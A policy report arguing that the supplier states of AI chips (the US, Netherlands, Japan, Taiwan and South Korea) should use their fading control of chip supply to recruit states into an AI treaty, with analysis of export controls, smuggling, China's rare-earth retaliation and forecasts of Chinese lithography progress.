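# Using the West's temporary control of AI chip supply to win members for AI treaties

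## Who controls AI chip production and why that control may not last

AI chips are processors that carry out the enormous numbers of parallel calculations behind modern AI systems. The processing power they supply is called compute, and developers need a great deal of it, both to train a system and to run it for users. Almost every leading AI chip depends on a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which this report calls the supplier states. These firms control the industry's chokepoints, the steps in the supply chain that have so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut off everyone else.

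Washington has so far used this position mainly to slow China's progress in chips and AI. The supplier states could also use it as leverage to win members for an international agreement on AI, by offering chips to countries that join and withholding them from countries that stay out. This leverage may not last, because China is working to replace foreign chip technology with its own, a process known as indigenization. If chip leverage is a wasting asset, one whose value falls with time whether or not anyone uses it, there is a case for using it early.

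### From design software to the data centre

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train many of the largest AI models, designs chips but owns no factories. Its engineers specify what the circuits should do, and design software turns that specification into a physical layout of tens of billions of transistors. The software then checks the layout against the factory's manufacturing rules, which number more than 25,000 for a recent generation of chips. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined share of the design software market held by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85%. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA belongs to the German group Siemens, which built it around an American firm. Customers find it hard to switch vendors because factories specify which checking tools they will accept, and changing one tool means running every later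 stage again.

*Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a brief digest of industry estimates, reports that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, account for most of the rest. The digest also reports that the world total is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that kept all its chips but got no new ones would have less than a third of its current share after a year.

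Nvidia sends its finished layout to a factory, usually one belonging to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer it deposits a material, coats it with a light-sensitive film, prints a pattern on the film with light, and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. The whole process can take six months. The printing step is lithography, and it sets the limit on how small the circuits can be. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 explains the limit with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

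CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus that light. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process. A manufacturer who wants smaller features therefore needs a shorter wavelength or a larger NA.

Immersion DUV machines take the second route, keeping a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to about 1.35. Their deep-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). EUV machines use extreme-ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives about 143 nm for immersion DUV and 41 nm for EUV, so with the same k₁ an EUV machine prints features about three and a half times finer.

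The industry names its chip generations 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and so on. The numbers no longer measure a real dimension on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer generation, which fits more transistors in the same area and does more calculation with the same electricity. Immersion DUV can reach the 7 nm generation through multipatterning, in which the factory splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), the method stops being practical below 7 nm. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm.

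ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company in the world that makes EUV machines. Each machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers. ASML also holds 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to Low and colleagues. These older machines still do most of the patterning on even a 3 nm chip. ASML's only competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon of Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly* reports that Nikon shipped 11 machines of the broader class that includes immersion DUV in the year to March 2024, and none in the first three quarters of its 2025 fiscal year. ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV machines and 48 EUV machines in 2025.

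TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea followed with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, with 5.4%, according to 蘇元和's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (Newtalk, 2026). These figures cover all contract-made chips, so they are only a loose guide to AI chips. They probably understate TSMC's lead over SMIC there, since SMIC has no EUV machines. Intel and Samsung, which are also based in supplier states, compete with TSMC at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did.

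Finished processors go into data centres, which also need memory, networking and power equipment. Ownership of AI compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may involve 100,000 or more chips in a year, but closing much of the gap would take millions.

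### How one government's law reaches another country's factory

No single state controls every step of AI chip production. The United States leads in design and design software, the Netherlands in lithography and Taiwan in fabrication. To control access to chips jointly, the supplier states need either an agreement among themselves or a law that applies across borders, and the United States has used both.

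The basic instrument is the export control, a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or services abroad or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the system. It keeps a list of controlled goods and a separate Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy. It also announces how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. How applications are treated can matter more than which goods are listed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that exporters certify an adequate supply at home and meet other conditions. This single notice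 improved China's chances of getting the chips, though they still required a licence. The Dutch government runs its own licensing system, and ASML needs its permission to export immersion DUV machines.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some goods that never entered the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), the law applies to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also applies if the plant that made the item, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. For example, if TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer using machines that embody American technology, the chip may fall under American law even though no American firm sells it. Whether TSMC then needs a licence depends on the type of chip, its destination,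 its use and the buyer. Because chip factories everywhere rely on some American tools or software, the rule gives Washington some control over most of the world's advanced chip production.

The main controls up to the end of 2024 came in the following order. Low and colleagues report the first, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records the rest.

| Date | Measure |
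|---|---|
| 2019 | The United States presses the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. Controls have kept EUV machines out of China ever since. |
| May 2020 | Washington widens the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories make for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. |
| October 2022 | Washington requires licences for advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for the equipment that makes advanced chips. |
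| 2023 | Washington negotiates terms with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with its own. |
| October 2023 | Washington closes a gap that Nvidia had used by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, just below the 2022 limits. |
| December 2024 | Washington adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, applies the foreign direct product rule to more chips and chipmaking equipment, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List. |

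The controls have gaps. The A800 differed from the A100 mainly in how fast it exchanged data with other chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600), and it remained useful for AI work. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used other design firms as intermediaries to have TSMC make its AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the December 2024 package aimed to "impair the capability" of certain countries to make advanced chips. Washington did not write the controls to win signatures on a treaty, but the package did exempt countries whose policies align with America's, which is a modest case of access in return for cooperation.

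### The treaty that does not yet exist

As of December 2026, no binding treaty both limits what its members may do with advanced AI and treats them differently from states that have not joined. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not involve chip supply. The question of using chip supply to win members therefore concerns a future treaty.

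*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what such a treaty might require. One example is a cap on the computing power used to train a single model. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and check that nobody was using them for a training run above the cap. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make this easier, because they concentrate compute in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

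Countries outside an agreement could undermine it by becoming haven states, where firms can do AI work that the agreement forbids or restricts elsewhere. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union agree to a cap on training, and a Gulf state with cheap energy and large data centres does not sign. A company that wants to exceed the cap can rent machines there and train its model legally. Even modest sites could be a problem, since Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. A treaty would need either to include potential haven states or to keep the chips from reaching them.

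The United States could also use the chokepoints without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart observe that if strong chip controls and tight security around AI models preserved America's lead, the US government could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. The case for using the leverage to secure a treaty assumes that such domestic control would not be enough or would not last.

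### The argument in premises

The argument for acting soon has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Control is real. The supplier states can deny other states the chips they need for advanced AI, or most of them.
2. Control is shrinking. China is building substitutes, and in time it may supply other countries as well as itself.
3. Control can buy membership. Some states that would otherwise stay out of an AI treaty would join it to gain or keep access to chips.
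4. Membership would outlast control. States that joined for the chips would remain members after they could get chips elsewhere.
5. Therefore the supplier states should use their control soon to bring important states into a treaty.

The second premise is the reason to act soon. Without it, the supplier states could wait until they had a better treaty to offer. Most of the treaty's benefit depends on the fourth, because members who leave as soon as they can buy chips elsewhere will have complied for only a few years. When they can do so depends on how fast the suppliers' control declines. Low and colleagues forecast that Chinese immersion DUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use around the mid-2030s, and Chinese EUV machines around the late 2030s.

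The West's control of chip supply may also last longer over some states than others. China can try to build its own chip industry, but a potential haven state usually cannot and would have to find another seller, most likely China. Western control over that state's supply could therefore continue after China's first successes in chipmaking, and weaken only when China has chips to spare.

The main objection to using this control is that doing so speeds its loss. Threatening to withhold chips shows a country that dependence is dangerous, which gives its government a reason to subsidise domestic suppliers and its companies a reason to buy from them even when foreign products are better. The Congressional Research Service records this worry about the existing controls, but also notes that China set out in 2014, years before the main controls, to build a world-leading industry in every part of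 the chip supply chain by 2030. Offers of chips might instead prolong dependence, and some advocates of looser controls hope that sales would keep Chinese buyers reliant on American firms. Supplier states give up little by using their leverage now if it is fading anyway, but if their pressure is causing the decline, each use has to achieve enough to justify the leverage lost.

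## How control of chip supply becomes leverage over a state

A threat to withhold chips can bring a state into an AI treaty only if losing the chips would cost that state more than joining. On a simple calculation of costs and benefits, its government joins if

p × Σ v(1 − s) > net cost of membership

Here v is the yearly value of the chips denied, and the replaceable share s is the fraction of those chips that the state could get from other sources. Σ sums over the years of the cut-off, and p is the chance that the suppliers carry out the threat. The net cost of membership is what the state gives up by obeying the treaty minus what it gains. It might give up income from AI projects it would otherwise host, and gain protection from dangerous projects elsewhere. Strictly, v should count only the benefit of the chips above their price, because a state that cannot buy them keeps its money.

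In this example, a state's v is $10 billion a year for five years, and its s rises as it finds more substitutes. The table compares a threat made today with the same threat made three years later.

| Year of cut-off | s, threat made today | Loss ($bn) | s, threat made three years later | Loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 40% | 6 |
| 2 | 20% | 8 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 7 | 60% | 4 |
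| 4 | 40% | 6 | 70% | 3 |
| 5 | 50% | 5 | 80% | 2 |
| Total | | 35 | | 20 |

If p is one half, the threat is worth $17.5 billion today and $10 billion three years later. A state whose net cost of membership is $12 billion would join now but not then.

The formula assumes that a state that joins the treaty will certainly get its chips. If a government doubts this, p should be the chance of losing the chips outside the treaty minus the chance of losing them inside it. If those chances are 50% and 20%, p falls to 0.3 and today's threat is worth only $10.5 billion. The suppliers therefore need a reputation for keeping promises as well as for carrying out threats.

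### What makes a state dependent

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out most of this logic in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which describes two ways trade adds to a country's power. The supply effect is the direct strength a country gains from imports, for instance when they supply its army. The influence effect comes from the power to interrupt trade that other countries need. It grows with the partner's gain from the trade (v) and with how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it (how slowly s rises).

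Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany bought a large part of its small neighbours' exports, while each neighbour accounted for only a small share of German trade, so ending the trade would have hurt them far more than Germany. Hirschman also noted that firms and regions that depend on such trade lobby for good relations with the dominant partner. A Gulf state that has built its economic plans around imported AI chips would fit this pattern well. China fits it less well, because it is a very large customer and sells the supplier states things they need.

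In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied the argument to networks rather than pairs of countries. Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs because that is efficient, and a government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the whole network. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. They also describe a panopticon effect, in which whoever controls the hub can watch what passes through it.

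Cutting off a state's chip supply conflicts with a treaty's need for information. Export licences show Washington who is buying which chips, and treaty inspectors would want the same information, but a complete cut-off ends it. Triolo reports in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a critique of American export controls, that the controls forced American firms to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories, and that the industry now knows much less about what happens there.

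### Why a cut-off works slowly

A chip embargo takes effect more slowly than an oil embargo, which hurts a country within weeks because the country burns its oil. A chip embargo stops a state from adding computing power, but the chips it has already installed keep running. It can train the same models and serve the same number of users for years, until the hardware wears out.

Its share of world compute therefore falls quickly, though recent figures suggest a somewhat slower fall than the 3.3-fold growth rate given earlier implies. Epoch AI's latest figures show the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A state's share depends on the installed total, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up two thirds of the stock at the end of it. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026,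 they come to about 1.67 times the end-2025 stock, and the total reaches 2.67 times its end-2025 level. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total reaches 6.8 times that level after two years and about 17 times after three.

A state that held 2% of world compute at the end of 2025 and received nothing afterwards would have 0.75% after one year, 0.3% after two and roughly 0.1% after three, even though its own capacity had not changed. This would matter little to a government that wants chips to run hospital software, but one that wants to compete at the frontier or attract foreign AI companies would no longer be able to do so after about two years.

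The delay also weakens the threat because a government can refuse to join, watch whether the suppliers hold firm, and change its mind later without losing much. Meanwhile, it can look for substitutes.

### Ways round a cut-off

Smuggling is the best-measured of these. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate channels, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely volumes. The combined estimate has a median equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, so the model uses a range of 10% to 80%.

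In the median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of all the compute in China and about 3% of the world's. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) concluded that smuggling was too small to matter much, but it relied on an earlier estimate of 6 to 10% of Chinese capacity for 2024, and its conclusion now looks too confident. Smuggling alone does not put s at one third, because China would have bought more compute in an open market than it has now. Smuggled chips also cost more, sometimes 1.5 or 2 times the manufacturer's price, which reduces their benefit.

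Smuggled chips mostly travel through third countries. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares customs records from 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A treaty's chip suppliers would therefore have to police the ports of treaty members as well as the target state.

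Renting is simpler, because a company can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet without moving anything across a border. Until recently, American law generally allowed Chinese companies to do this. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting this, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that use controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for firms based in the United States.

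Renting chips in foreign data centres also creates a new dependence. The owner can end access in an afternoon, whereas nobody abroad can switch off ordinary chips that a state has already installed at home. A state that rents to escape the gradual effects of a supply cutoff therefore risks a sudden loss of computing power if the owner's government belongs to the treaty or obeys the suppliers.

The last way for a state to get around Western control is to buy from China, once China has chips to spare. That may take some time, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay far below Nvidia's through 2028. A small haven state might not have to wait, because it would gain a lot from a few thousand chips, which China could give up with little sacrifice.

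### How much the chips are worth

Chinese developers are close to the frontier despite being denied the best chips. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Kimi is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI measures a wider gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. If a state can have AI this good without Western chips, v may be much smaller than the price of the hardware suggests.

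However, the three-month gap is not a fair test of a tight cut-off, because Chinese companies reached it while smuggling American chips in bulk and renting more abroad. The comparison also covers only models available to the public, so it leaves out whatever the leading American companies have built but not released.

More importantly, a government with no AI industry of its own can download Kimi for free, but it still needs chips to run it. A developer trains a model once, but every user and automated task then needs computing power for as long as it runs. Open-weight models may even make chips more valuable to such a state, because they give it a good model to run on them. They also make a modest haven more dangerous to a treaty, since a project there could start from a near-frontier model instead of training one from scratch.

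Governments sign treaties, so the v in the joining condition is the government's valuation. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips badly, as their legal and illegal purchases show, but their government has been less keen. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a panel of commentators from September 2025, notes that China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy from Nvidia. Beijing's v may therefore be well below what Chinese companies would pay.

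Control of chip supply probably gives little leverage over whether a state can have a capable model, but a good deal over how much AI it can run. That is a reason to use it on states that want to host large data centres.

### Threats work better than sanctions

A government that would give in to a cut-off has good reason to give in before it starts, because it can make the same concession without the damage. Daniel Drezner builds on this point in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), arguing that economic pressure succeeds disproportionately at the threat stage, and that studies of imposed sanctions leave these successes out. The governments that end up under sanctions are those that have already decided they would rather bear them than concede.

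This selection helps explain why imposed sanctions have a poor record. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied mostly sanctions that governments had imposed, and judged about 34% of their cases at least partly successful. Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev (2009) tried to correct for the selection with a dataset of 888 episodes between 1971 and 2000, including threats that no one carried out. It records negotiated settlements separately from outright concessions by the target, and the success rate depends heavily on whether settlements are included. Settlements should count here, because a state that bargained over the terms of an AI treaty and then signed it would have reached such a settlement.

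By this reasoning, the supplier states have already used up part of their leverage over China. Washington has withheld the most advanced chips since 2022, so it can no longer threaten to cut them off, but it can still threaten to tighten the controls or offer to relax them. Many potential haven states still receive chips, so they have more to lose from a cutoff.

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), gives a further reason to expect more from friendly states than from rivals. A government that expects future conflict with the state threatening it worries that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute, and will accept large losses to avoid conceding. Allies worry less about this and concede more, although states are less inclined to threaten them with sanctions. China would presumably see a US demand to join a treaty in exchange for chips as one round in a long contest,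 and would count having yielded among the drawbacks of membership.

Suppliers also lose sales when they carry out a threat. Triolo cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found export controls impose significant costs on the American firms that make the controlled technology. Cutting off a small customer costs suppliers less than cutting off a large one, so p should be higher for a Gulf state than for China. China can lower p further by threatening to retaliate.

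### China's counter-leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 4 April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets. This disrupted supply and soon threatened production at car plants and other factories in America and Europe.

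Washington relaxed some of its chip controls over the following months, notably by letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. One contributor to the ChinaFile panel linked this directly to the magnet cut-off, arguing that it wrongly convinced Washington that China had all the leverage and so led to a series of American concessions. Another thought the administration was reluctant to expand its chip controls because it feared losing the licences. Both are interpretations of the administration's motives, and it had other reasons to want chip sales. But the sequence fits the theory closely, since a short, sharp cut-off of something with few substitutes was followed by concessions to keep the supply flowing.

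The next round of restrictions went faster. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to affiliates of companies already on its lists. Ten days later China restricted exports of five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule does for chips. The two governments then met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend these new measures for a year. Camba points out that Beijing won a pause in the affiliates rule by threatening costs to American industry. The April licensing requirements for the original seven rare earths stayed in force throughout.

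The truce has held unevenly. In June 2026 China added ten American firms to its export control list (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026). On 9 November it extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls, but only to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A separate suspension, covering other critical minerals bound for the United States, runs to 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). A week after the 9 November extension, and days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented compute. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes Beijing's "strong dissatisfaction" and quotes an analyst who expected bargaining until the January deadline. The meeting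 did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

China's ability to retaliate has therefore made American chip controls more damaging to the United States, but it has not stopped them. In the worked example, if fear of retaliation cut p from one half to one quarter, today's threat would be worth $8.75 billion. That is less than it would be worth after a three-year delay with p still at one half.

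China's mineral leverage may also be temporary. Camba argues that it will fade while America's chip leverage lasts. After China restricted rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010, prices rose sharply and Japan developed other sources. New mines and refineries in Australia, Canada, Norway and elsewhere could weaken China's position by the early 2030s if they open as planned. Triolo expects the licensing system to constrain American action against China for at least a decade, and thinks a replacement for the magnets in missile guidance is years away. The two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because Camba concedes that heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, will take longest to replace. Camba is less persuasive in arguing that each use of a chokepoint weakens it for China but not for America. Under either forecast, the supplier states would face Chinese retaliation for at least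 the next several years.

Beijing has tried the same bargain on Europe. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it would keep easing rare-earth licences for European buyers and hoped Europe would reciprocate on licences for Chinese firms (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). ASML sells its machines under Dutch licences, so such offers could matter as much as threats against Washington. Few potential haven states control anything the suppliers cannot buy elsewhere, so the suppliers could threaten them more credibly than they could threaten China, unless China retaliated on their behalf.

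## How fast China is replacing foreign chip technology

China can design a usable AI chip and manufacture it at roughly the generation TSMC reached in 2018, but it still prints the circuits with machines from ASML. How fast the replaceable share s rises therefore depends on chip design, manufacturing, and lithography, which are advancing at different speeds. Lithography is the furthest behind and holds back the other two, because a designer can use only the transistors a factory can print.

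### Forecasting lithography from ASML's history

Low and colleagues forecast when China will reach large-scale commercial use of two kinds of Chinese-made chipmaking machines. Immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips would let China produce far more AI chips, and EUV machines for chips at 5 nm and below would let it produce much better ones.

The forecast is based on how long ASML and its customers took to get from one stage to the next, because ASML has almost no rivals to compare it with. It adds that interval to a Chinese starting date. The industry-level version counts from when the industry began work on the technology, while the product-level version counts from the old ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one. Each version has an early and a late estimate.

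| Milestone and version | Interval in ASML's history | Chinese starting date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2002, founding of SMEE | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first comparable machine | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its first 7 nm-capable model (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
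| DUV, product, late | 11 years, from the 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2025, the same prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 23 years, from the start of commercial development (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2015, the "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | The same 23 years | 2021, when Huawei took a central role | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025, China's EUV prototype | 2037 |
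| EUV, product, late | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025, the same prototype | 2039 |

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) is the older of China's two main lithography companies, and Yuliangsheng is a newer one with ties to Huawei. The midpoints are about 2035 for immersion DUV in both versions, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. The mid-2030s and late-2030s dates given earlier come from these midpoints.

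The product-level version deserves more weight. SMEE is a poor stand-in for the whole Chinese industry, since it has never sold an immersion machine and Yuliangsheng seems to have overtaken it. The product-level version avoids that problem by starting from what China has built, but it relies on press reports to match a secret machine to an old ASML model.

The narrow ranges in the product-level version are misleading because they account for uncertainty about dates but not about China's speed. If China needed two thirds of the time ASML took, the same method would give 2030 to 2032 for immersion DUV and 2033 to 2034 for EUV. If it needed 1.5 times as long as ASML, the method would give 2037 to 2041 for immersion DUV and 2043 to 2046 for EUV.

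Low and colleagues discuss what might make China faster or slower than ASML, but they don't estimate the total effect. China knows which approaches worked. ASML tried making EUV light from xenon before it switched to tin droplets, for example, and China can skip that step. It can also steal designs, take apart the ASML machines it owns and hire ASML's former staff. People in China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those recruits. A single engineer can make a large difference. Liang Mong Song, who came to SMIC after working at TSMC and Samsung, raised its yield of working 14 nm chips from 3% to 95% in under a year. The Chinese state is also spending heavily, and AI tools may speed up the software and simulation work.

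However, a lithography machine improves only when a chipmaker runs real wafers through it and reports what goes wrong. ASML did this with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which had more experience than any Chinese chipmaker and invested in ASML to keep the EUV work going. Chinese factories have preferred ASML's machines wherever they could get them. China's component suppliers are weak too. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the country's light-sensitive film even for older DUV machines, and have barely started on film for EUV.

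For immersion DUV, these considerations probably point to a date somewhat before the mid-2030s, because Beijing has dealt with the chipmakers' reluctance. Since the end of 2025, it has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A purchasing rule helps much less with EUV, where China still has to create suppliers of the mirrors, light sources and film that ASML's partners spent decades developing.

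### How the choice of milestone changes the date

ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and a high-volume model in 2017, and chipmakers put EUV into commercial use in 2019. Any of those years is a defensible answer to when ASML "had EUV". Much of the disagreement about China's progress comes from the same ambiguity.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Low and colleagues point out that ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial for 13 years. China's existing prototype arguably already qualifies as pre-commercial, so Patel's EUV forecast is compatible with commercial use in the late 2030s. The disagreement is over DUV, though Patel may mean fully domestic machines that cannot yet make 7 nm chips in volume.

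The bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines in two to five years and thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that the analysts compared patents for light sources and lasers, and found China about where ASML stood in 2004. The comparison suggests slow progress, although patents are a weak guide to whether a company can assemble 100,000 parts into a reliable machine. ASML's customers began commercial EUV production about 15 years after 2004, so at the same pace China would begin in 2041. Those customers reached 7 nm production with immersion DUV 14 years after 2004, so China could build DUV machines in quantity by 2031 and still be years from using them to make good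 AI chips.

ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, but didn't specify a milestone. Forecasting questions have to specify one, though it may not be the one that matters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023) asked *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* In September 2025, the combined forecast from 38 users was 80%. But a company can market a machine long before a factory can depend on it. Another Metaculus question is about when China will have a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might meet that condition.

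*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, by the American research institute RAND, compares two ways of forecasting China's progress in lithography. One is the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's, and the other is open crowd forecasting. Low and colleagues find that RAND's forecasts, like those on the forecasting site Metaculus, are sensitive to how the questions are worded.

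| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 (2030 according to people in the project) |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV machines, pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028 to 2031 |
| Metaculus | A Chinese firm markets an EUV machine | 80% chance before 2033 |
| ASML's chief executive | Unspecified | 2034 to 2039 |
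| Low and colleagues | 7 nm-capable immersion DUV in large-scale commercial use | Mid-2030s |
| UBS | A viable EUV machine | After 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | EUV in large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |

Leverage depends mainly on when China reaches commercial volume, because prototypes don't provide a usable supply of chips. On all but the fastest of these forecasts, a five-year cut-off that began in 2027 would end before Chinese immersion DUV machines were making 7 nm chips at scale. On every forecast, it would end before Chinese EUV machines were producing at scale. Chinese lithography therefore does little to weaken a threat of cut-off made now, but could greatly weaken one made in the early 2030s. Prototypes may still affect bargaining, since a government that expects substitutes soon has more reason to hold out.

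### The lithography machines of 2026

China began producing immersion DUV machines this summer. In July, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five. Chipmakers will run test wafers through the machines before using them to make products.

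ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines a year, so five machines equal 4% of its output and 20 would equal 15%. The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm through multipatterning. Multipatterning depends on precise alignment, and Aishengna has published no figures for alignment or speed. ASML's best immersion machines align layers to within 2.5 nm and process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware.

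The news sent ASML's shares down 8% in a day, but it fits the slow forecasts well. Low and colleagues had matched China's 2025 prototype to machines from 2007, and they already expected a Chinese machine in 2027 that would resemble the model ASML shipped in 2009. China is therefore advancing about as fast as ASML did then, or is perhaps a year ahead of that pace.

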